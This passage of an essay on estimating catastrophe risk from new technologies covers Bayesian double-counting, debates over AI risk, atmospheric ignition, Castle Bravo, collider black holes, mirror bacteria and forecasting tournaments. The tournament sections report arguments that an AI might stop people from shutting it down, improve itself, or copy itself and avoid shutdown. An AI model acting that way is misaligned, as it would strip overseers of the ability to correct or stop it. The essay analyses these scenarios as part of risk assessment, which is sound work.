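Suppose a critic decides that a property has a Bayes factor of 10, which raises the risk from 0.98% to 9.0%. He then adds that there is a 50% chance the property makes the record irrelevant, and he puts the risk at 20% if it does. Using 9.0% for r, he gets an overall risk of 14.5%.

He has counted the property twice. r is defined as the risk if the record applies despite the property, so the property can't also be a reason to multiply r by almost ten. And he presumably chose 20% for q because of what the property might do. He should have stopped at 9.0% or used only the second calculation, which gives 10.5%. The error is small here, but it grows if he also narrows the reference class because of the property, or adds another factor for experts who are worried about the same thing.

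The first calculation suits a property that some past technologies had, because we can then estimate its share. The second suits a property that takes the technology outside the range of the record. Both can be used together if the Bayes factor comes from other evidence, such as an accident during testing. In that case, the factor should be applied to the total at the end and based on how probable that evidence was under each assumption.

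Defenders of the inductive argument can also double-count evidence. Someone who lowers the starting estimate to 1 in 10,000 because technologies have always been harmless, and then updates on a hundred harmless technologies, has used the same record twice.

### Whether anyone can estimate q

Much of the disagreement about new technologies is about q, and some writers doubt that anyone can put a number on it. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds a worse condition that John Kay and Mervyn King call *radical uncertainty*, in which people can't even think of all the relevant events. The recent dispute is about AI, but the arguments would apply to any technology without close precedents.

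The economist Tyler Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, so nobody can foresee what AI will do, and every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He also thinks that long discussion makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a changed society would hold together.

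On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, which is to argue that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have almost no idea what would happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. He also recalls doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. His own estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI is 33%, and he complains that "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

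Alexander is right about the inference. The total risk can also be high even if each scenario is improbable, since 200 separate ways to die with a probability of 0.1% each add up to 20%. But he treats Cowen's conclusion as a claim about probability, and Cowen is mostly arguing about what to do. When critics ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, Cowen answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the calm period that Americans have lived through is ending anyway. That argument can work even if q is large, but it requires the risk to be similar whether or not people go ahead with AI, and Cowen gives little reason to believe that. His point about pessimism is better. If people would find a destructive story persuasive whether or not it was true, its persuasiveness is weak evidence for a high q.

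The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability:

- *Induction* needs a reference class, and they think that nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
- *Deduction* needs a reliable theory. Astronomers have one for asteroids, and they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a theory for technological progress and government.
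- *Subjective judgment* only hides the lack of the other two. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, and few participants changed their minds.

A good track record doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who consistently exaggerates tiny risks could still have an excellent one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

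Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. In the two-part formula, those are 1 − w and q. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, and should prefer policies that help across a range of risks, even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, as they claim. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related objection, that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using rough and disputed probabilities, as the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger did.

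Marco Grossi provides the best demonstration of how arbitrary q can be, in a 2025 commentary that shares the title *What Are the Odds* with Lundgren's essay on nuclear war. He examines a model in which humanity survives powerful AI if any of four safeguards works: technical limits, a ban, AI systems with harmless goals, or human oversight. Someone with no information might give each a 50% chance of failing if the earlier ones fail, so the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Then Grossi changes how the person lists the possibilities:

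- Adding one category for safeguards that nobody has thought of, also with a 50% chance of failing, halves the risk to 3.1%.
- If that category turns out to contain four safeguards, the risk is 0.39%.
- If two of the three ways to achieve oversight depend on safeguards that have already failed, the risk is 10.4%.

The highest of these estimates is about 27 times the lowest, though the person was equally ignorant each time. Grossi infers that we probably can't give the risk a number or even a range, only a value that depends on what we assume about the unknown safeguards. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that the risk is significantly higher than 6.25% even for someone with no information. His examples are a strong objection to values of q derived from ignorance, such as Alexander's 50%, but a weaker objection to values based on knowledge of how each safeguard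 works.

Someone who can't estimate q can still work out which values would change a decision. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could justify a figure that low without further argument.

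Suppose a government would restrict a technology if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 5%. Let r be the risk if the record of past technologies applies to this one, and q the risk if it doesn't. If r is 1% and the government is 90% sure that the record applies, it should restrict the technology only if q is above 41%. If it is 50% sure, the threshold is 9%. With a 9% threshold, advisers who put q at 15% and 40% would both favor restriction. Advisers who put q at 1% and 15% would disagree about whether to restrict the technology, and to settle that they would need to discuss how it might kill everyone.

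## Gathering evidence on the mechanism

Advisers who disagree about q, the risk if the record doesn't apply, need evidence about how the new property would cause a catastrophe, because knowing only that the property exists tells them little. The less often a harmless technology would produce that evidence, the stronger the evidence can be, because this frequency limits its Bayes factor.

### Five kinds of evidence

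The table runs from the evidence that harmless technologies produce most often to the evidence they produce most rarely.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A complete causal path | The disaster has no obvious missing step | People can write such paths for harmless technologies |
| A calculation from established science | The quantities are large enough for the path to work | It omits a process or uses a wrong input |
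| A test of a single step | That step really happens | Nobody doubted the step, or the test conditions were unrealistic |
| A small failure of the predicted kind | The path works on a small scale | The failure had another cause, or cannot grow |
| Failures that grow as the property strengthens | The property drives the failures | People used the technology more, or the growth will level off |

A causal path is a list of steps from the property to everyone's death, including why nobody stops it. Frightening stories are easy to write. Freitas-Groff could tell one for about 81 past inventions, none of which caused extinction. A complete path is harder to write, but its detail can make it more convincing even though every added step makes it less probable. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of following from the ones before have only an 11% chance of all happening. A path is mainly useful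 for working out what to calculate and test.

Tests help most when they address the step people doubt. Suppose a path to catastrophe has five steps, four with a 95% chance each and one with a 10% chance, so the whole path has an 8.1% chance. Proving one of the likely steps raises the total to 8.6%, but proving the doubtful one raises it to 81%. A critic who reports that researchers have "confirmed three of the five steps" therefore adds little to the case if the doubtful step is not among them.

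A small failure is better evidence for a mechanism if someone predicted it, because after an accident people can find a resemblance to almost any warning. When failures become more frequent, the rate per use is more informative than the total. If accidents rise from 10 to 40 a year while use of the technology quadruples, each use is as safe as before. But if the rate per use rises with the strength of the new property, chance and wider use become poor explanations.

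This order is a rule of thumb, and a calculation with a huge margin can outweigh a dozen ambiguous accidents. Some dangers also have no effect until they cross a threshold, and then they have their full effect. They produce no small failures to learn from, so people have to judge them from calculations and tests of individual steps.

### Ignition of the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how physicists responded. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But physicists could not rule it out, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

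Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The feared path was short:

1. The bomb heats the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse.
2. Each fusion releases energy, which heats the neighbouring air.
3. More nitrogen fuses there, and the reaction spreads.

Hot air also loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. The three scientists therefore calculated the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the *safety factor*. The reaction dies out if this ratio is above 1.

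Where data were lacking, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" made the assumption that maximized the danger. For instance, it counted every direct hit between two nitrogen nuclei as a fusion and assumed that the fragments deposited all their energy where the reaction occurred. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and fell to about 1.6 at just over 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees.

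A factor of 1.6 gives little protection against a mistake. Most of the reassurance came from a separate calculation of what it would take to reach that temperature. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, or the energy would leak out before the reaction could sustain itself. Heating that much air would take over a thousand tonnes of fission fuel burning with perfect efficiency, and a real bomb contained a few kilograms. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report as saying that collisions between electrons and light would also drain energy from the reaction in a fireball that large.

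The three scientists nevertheless called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". They also could not rule out some more complicated way for the atmosphere to burn. Teller had written to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the doubtful step in the early 1950s, when hydrogen bombs were expected to release up to a thousand times more energy. It built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the figures mattered. They found that fusion was less probable than the 1946 report had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that a bomb heats air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature the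 nuclei rarely get close enough to fuse.

Stars provide another check, since some contain nitrogen at high temperatures for billions of years and astronomers have never seen it burn unusually fast. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory asked what would make ignition possible. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons would have to go off. This answer is more useful than a bare "no" because it shows how far real conditions are from dangerous ones.

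Wiescher and Langanke also point out that the 1946 report left out a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The reaction had no bearing on whether the air would burn, but Teller and his colleagues missed it even though they had studied what a bomb does to nitrogen.

### The Castle Bravo yield

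On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses readily, but supposedly missed that the explosion's fast neutrons would also make tritium from lithium-7. Ord and colleagues use the test as an example of a flawed calculation and give this oversight as the flaw. Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion* also blames the designers' misjudgement of the lithium fuel.

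That explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024, *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*) recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos software and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's software. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but few documents survive, and we may never know the real cause.

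The lithium story lasted for seventy years, even in internal Los Alamos documents, because nearly every part of it is true. The bomb contained lithium-7, and fast neutrons turn lithium-7 into tritium. Physicists knew very little about this reaction before the test. Between March and July 1954, their estimate of how readily it happens rose more than sixfold, to close to the modern value. The story is wrong only about the size of the effect, and nobody could have found that error by checking that each step was possible. Any causal path described without numbers, including one that ends in extinction, can be wrong in the same way.

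Castle Bravo still shows that expert calculations can be wrong by a factor of two, even when the experts built the device themselves. It also shows the difference between a best estimate and an upper bound. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* that the yield of 15 megatons was not a total surprise. On 18 February the designers had sent the test's scientific leaders an upper limit for safety planning that allowed for a yield that large. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff to plan aircraft distances around a figure above 15 megatons, which may have saved lives.

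The explosion was larger than the best estimate but within the upper bound, and about 665 islanders still received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because the cloud would have been almost as large. Setting a correct limit on the yield was not enough to keep people safe when the prediction of where the fallout would land was wrong.

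The 1946 ignition argument was a bound, which makes it more trustworthy than the Bravo prediction. Someone judging a safety calculation should find out whether it is a bound or a prediction, and whether its margin is larger than the errors experts have made in similar work.

### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was designed to smash protons together at 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), more than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. The most direct reply is that collisions at this energy are not new. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the atmosphere for billions of years, some with collision energies above 100 TeV, so they have already produced anything the LHC can make.

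Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, accept this argument but point out that, although the collisions have a precedent on Earth, slow-moving products might not. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving very fast and may pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so some of its products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

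Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate at once. Giddings and Mangano assumed it would not, to find out whether the Earth would be safe anyway. If the black hole had an electric charge, electrical forces would slow it down. The Earth would stop charged black holes up to a mass of about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both have survived, so charged black holes are harmless.

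An uncharged black hole could pass through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival doesn't show that such black holes are harmless. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even fast, uncharged black holes, and astronomers know of many white dwarfs that are over a billion years old.

The rest of the argument depends on gravity at short distances. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very small scales. At some *crossover distance*, gravity would return to its familiar strength. The larger that distance, the faster a trapped black hole would grow. Nobody knows the distance, so Giddings and Mangano covered every possibility:

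- If it is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do the Earth noticeable harm.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

The two ranges overlap, so every value falls under at least one of the arguments. At each uncertain point, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to safety, which meant the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. The evidence from stars was necessary because, with two extra dimensions of the largest size, their worst-case estimate of the growth time in the Earth was only tens of thousands of years.

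The argument from white dwarfs also avoids Ćirković and colleagues' objection to earlier collider arguments, that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. People would have survived the destruction of distant white dwarfs and could have noticed that old ones were missing.

The argument covers the property only up to the strength for which someone has checked it. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) recalculated how many black holes a proposed 100 TeV collider could make, how many the Earth would trap, and what such black holes would do to white dwarfs and neutron stars.

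### Mirror bacteria

There is no natural experiment for mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same set. They build proteins from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror life. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* along with a 299-page technical report. Two of the scientists later wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

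They had no mirror organism to study, so they built the case mostly from existing experiments and established biology. Their path runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone builds a mirror bacterium that can live and divide.
2. It gets out of the laboratory, by accident or on purpose.
3. It finds enough food, although it can't use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat.
4. It infects people, animals and plants, whose immune systems mostly fail to respond.
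5. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check cannot attack it, so it spreads.

The fourth step depends on shape. Much of the immune system works by fitting its own molecules to those of an invader, and a mirror molecule may not fit, just as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. Evidence for this comes from single mirror molecules, which researchers have made for decades. These molecules resist breakdown in the body and tend not to provoke an immune reaction. Drug developers want them for these same properties, just as CFCs were useful because of the property that made them dangerous.

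If the proposed mechanism is right, a mirror bacterium would lack two of the limits that kept earlier technologies from causing catastrophe, because its effects would not stay local and it would need no operator. Adamala and colleagues did not put a probability on the outcome. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024), they write that mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune mechanisms, and say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. One biologist made a much stronger claim to *The Guardian*, that the infections would spread "without check".

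The warning has one of Mazur's signs of reliability, since it came from ordinary research at recognised institutions. It also went against the interests of authors who had hoped to build such organisms. But respected biologists also described a plausible danger from their own work on recombinant DNA, and later tests did not confirm it.

The main scientific doubt is whether a mirror bacterium could infect cells well. Its mirrored molecules might hide it from the immune system, but bacteria also infect by fitting their molecules to those of their host, so the same property might make it poor at infecting cells. British government science advisers have raised this uncertainty, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. A shortage of food is another possible obstacle. Either obstacle could prevent a catastrophe or only slow it.

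Several of the scientists helped plan meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore during 2025 to examine the findings, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024). As of autumn 2026, nobody has made a mirror organism. The World Health Organization thinks it is at least about a decade away, kz24.news reports, and the two authors in Think Global Health gave a range of 10 to 30 years. The kz24.news report also describes a 2026 warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, a July proposal by the research organisation RAND to prevent the creation of mirror life worldwide, and a conference in Singapore on 28 September. The proposals it describes would not restrict research on single mirror molecules.

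Of the five kinds of evidence, the warning about mirror bacteria has a stated path to catastrophe and experimental support for parts of that path. There have been no small failures, and there may never be a safe one, because a single escaped bacterium that could thrive outside the lab might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Biologists can still test the doubtful steps without building the organism. For example, they can measure how immune cells respond to larger mirror structures, or how well ordinary bacteria grow using only nutrients that have no left or right form.

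### Evidence that would lower the estimate

A disaster happens only if every step leading to it happens, so a critic has to support all the steps, while a defender has to disprove only one. The best evidence of safety is therefore a bound that rules out a necessary step by a margin larger than the errors experts have made in similar calculations. A natural precedent can be just as good if it matches the technology in the respects relevant to the mechanism. The cosmic-ray argument for collider safety had to include white dwarfs because cosmic-ray collisions with Earth only partly match collisions in a collider.

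Evidence against one path to catastrophe doesn't necessarily lower the risk from others. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, with 8 percentage points from a path that critics have described and 2 from paths that nobody has thought of. If a test result makes a necessary step of the described path a hundred times less probable, those 8 points fall to 0.08 and the total falls to about 2.1%. Further tests of the same path can lower the total by at most another 0.08 points. The ozone hole is a reason not to set the risk from unknown paths at zero, since the worst damage came by a path that no forecast had included.

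Predicted failures that don't happen should also lower the estimated probability of danger. Suppose a critic gives a certain small failure a 60% chance of occurring within five years if the technology is dangerous and 20% if it is harmless. If the failure occurs, the odds of danger triple, and if it doesn't, they halve. A critic who would raise the estimate after a failure should therefore lower it after five years without one. Those years count as evidence only if people were looking for the failure and the property was already strong enough to cause it, so they may not be evidence against a danger that appears only above some threshold.

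Finally, the makers may find that they don't need the property. Phoenix and Drexler argued that nanotechnology does not need machines that reproduce on their own, and drug developers can make mirror molecules without making a mirror cell. Such a discovery lowers the risk even if the mechanism is real, as long as nobody has another reason to build the dangerous version.

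## Checking how base-rate forecasts have done on new technology

Evidence on a mechanism can take years to gather, and people have to make forecasts in the meantime. Skilled forecasters usually start from base rates. This has worked well, but on questions quite unlike whether a new technology will end humanity. Researchers have collected forecasts about AI from worried and unworried people and have begun to check them against events.

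### Where the case for base rates comes from

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave the classic argument for base-rate forecasting in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). In the 1970s Kahneman belonged to a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members' estimates of how much longer the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared. He said about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had already known this when he made his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish.

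Kahneman and Lovallo called a forecast based on figures for similar teams the outside view. The members' own estimates, which they built from the details of the plan, were the inside view. People who take the inside view imagine the plan going roughly as intended and leave out most of the ways it could be delayed.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasters on a much larger scale. In tournaments that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for several hundred questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Tetlock called the top 2% *superforecasters*. They typically began with a base rate and adjusted it for the details of the case.

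Base rates suit questions about whether a leader will lose office because history contains many comparable cases. Most of the questions also resolved within about a year, so forecasters soon found out when they were wrong. Questions about extinction have neither advantage. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concedes that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback comes slowly and early events that indicate the long-run outcome are hard to find.

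### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, tried anyway by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. Hadshar explains that they refined their forecasts over four stages, partly in teams, and could win prizes for the quality of their written reasons.

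The institute could not wait until 2100 to score the long-run answers, so it used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant also predicted the other participants' answers, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores.

The table gives the median AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, including the two for extinction by 2100 that Narayanan and Kapoor cite against such estimates. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left, and a 10% catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

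| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 10% catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 10% catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters treated AI as more dangerous than an ordinary invention. They put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which is five times their figure for nuclear weapons and almost 90 times their figure for all natural causes together. It is still less than half of the 0.98% that Laplace's rule gives after a hundred harmless technologies. Someone who started from 0.98% and applied a Bayes factor of about 3 would reach the experts' 3%, and that factor is modest for a group with a reputation for alarm.

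### Reasons for low and high forecasts

Each team summarized its members' main arguments. The arguments for a low forecast were mostly about how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in tribes without outside contact, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others expected people to fight back, or pointed out that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had failed. One team thought the logistics made extinction very unlikely under "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

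Teams with members who gave high forecasts listed ways an AI could kill people, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war and control of supply chains. They added that an AI might have a reason to stop people from shutting it down, that it might improve itself until it found methods nobody has thought of, and that it might need to succeed only once. One team cited Drexler's grey goo.

The argument from the Sahara is a good one because it concerns a step that extinction requires, but it can't explain much of the disagreement. The superforecasters and the experts differed mainly on whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and remote villages have little bearing on that. They were close on whether a 10% catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its forecast for a 10% catastrophe gives a chance of about 18% for the superforecasters and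 25% for the experts, though these figures are rough because they are ratios of medians.

The superforecasters and experts also did not differ mainly on whether powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that by 2070 there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as much. The estimate from the superforecasters who answered rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times as high with it.

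### Why few people changed their minds

Hardly any participants changed their minds after months of argument, even though they were offered money for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. In support of this explanation, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried other people were.

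The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts has an innocent explanation too. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only above a certain level of ability should agree with everyone else about the next few years and disagree about 2100. Misjudging what other participants believed is harder to explain innocently.

Other results suggest that the answers reflected people's general outlook as well as what they knew about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which a particular property of AI would not explain. Readers of the announcement also pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half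 of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't reliably show whom to trust about AI, because predicting what one's colleagues will say is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.088%, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, just five people, put it at 0.24%. But the superforecasters scored well because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew.

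People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how they are asked. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had a view. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would matter when comparing 0.38% with 3%.

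### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with those answers. Four of the questions were about AI systems' scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

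| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The last column shows the Bayes factor for the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, but the results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. The combined factor is probably closer to any one of the four than to 65.

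Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so this table alone doesn't show that base rates fail for new technology or that forecasters always underrate it. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts forecast faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

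Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about improbable events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change does very well on such questions but misses every sudden advance, and it would have been badly wrong about all four AI tests.

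The two rules also show that "start from the base rate" is ambiguous advice. When a technology is improving quickly, a forecaster can use either its past level or its past rate of improvement as the base rate. People who argue from the record of harmless technologies use a level, the share of technologies that caused extinction. Critics who say that technology can do more damage as it advances use a trend. The tournament's results don't settle which is better for forecasting extinction, because a record with no extinctions can't show when one would come, whether forecasters use its level or its trend.

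The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would indicate whose long-run forecasts to believe, but it found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about the rest of the century. One reason may be that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of the short-run indicators, so the results could not strongly favour either group.

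### An attempt to find what would change people's minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why they disagreed. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

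They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a slightly broader outcome than extinction. Matthews (2024) reports that this also included a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than 1% of what it does now.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
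| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the discussion. They had understood each other, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The institute also asked them to propose *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. On average, the participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5%.

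That is a small share, but nobody should have expected a large one. If the answer to a single question were sure to bring two informed people closer together, they would probably have moved closer before learning it. The starting points were also far apart. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 208, which few test results could supply.

The sides also wanted different evidence. The worried experts' best cruxes concerned *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI actually seeking power, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the summary defended the worried side's use of such arguments, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts more of the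 same does not. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when people have to make them, and that it counts against an argument if it barely moves people with a good record of prediction. The reply is a fair reason for caution, though these sceptics earned their record on questions that seldom needed long arguments.

The cruxes rested on two different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Neither side could use the tournament record to defend its choice, so each argued from its own reference class, though more carefully than people usually do in such disputes.

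Over a longer period the two sides nearly agreed, which suggests that much of their dispute was about when AI would be dangerous rather than whether it would be. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median worried expert gave 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried experts' was 2045.

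### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that repeatedly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. The 2022 error had therefore persisted, even though the forecasters had more recent progress to learn from.

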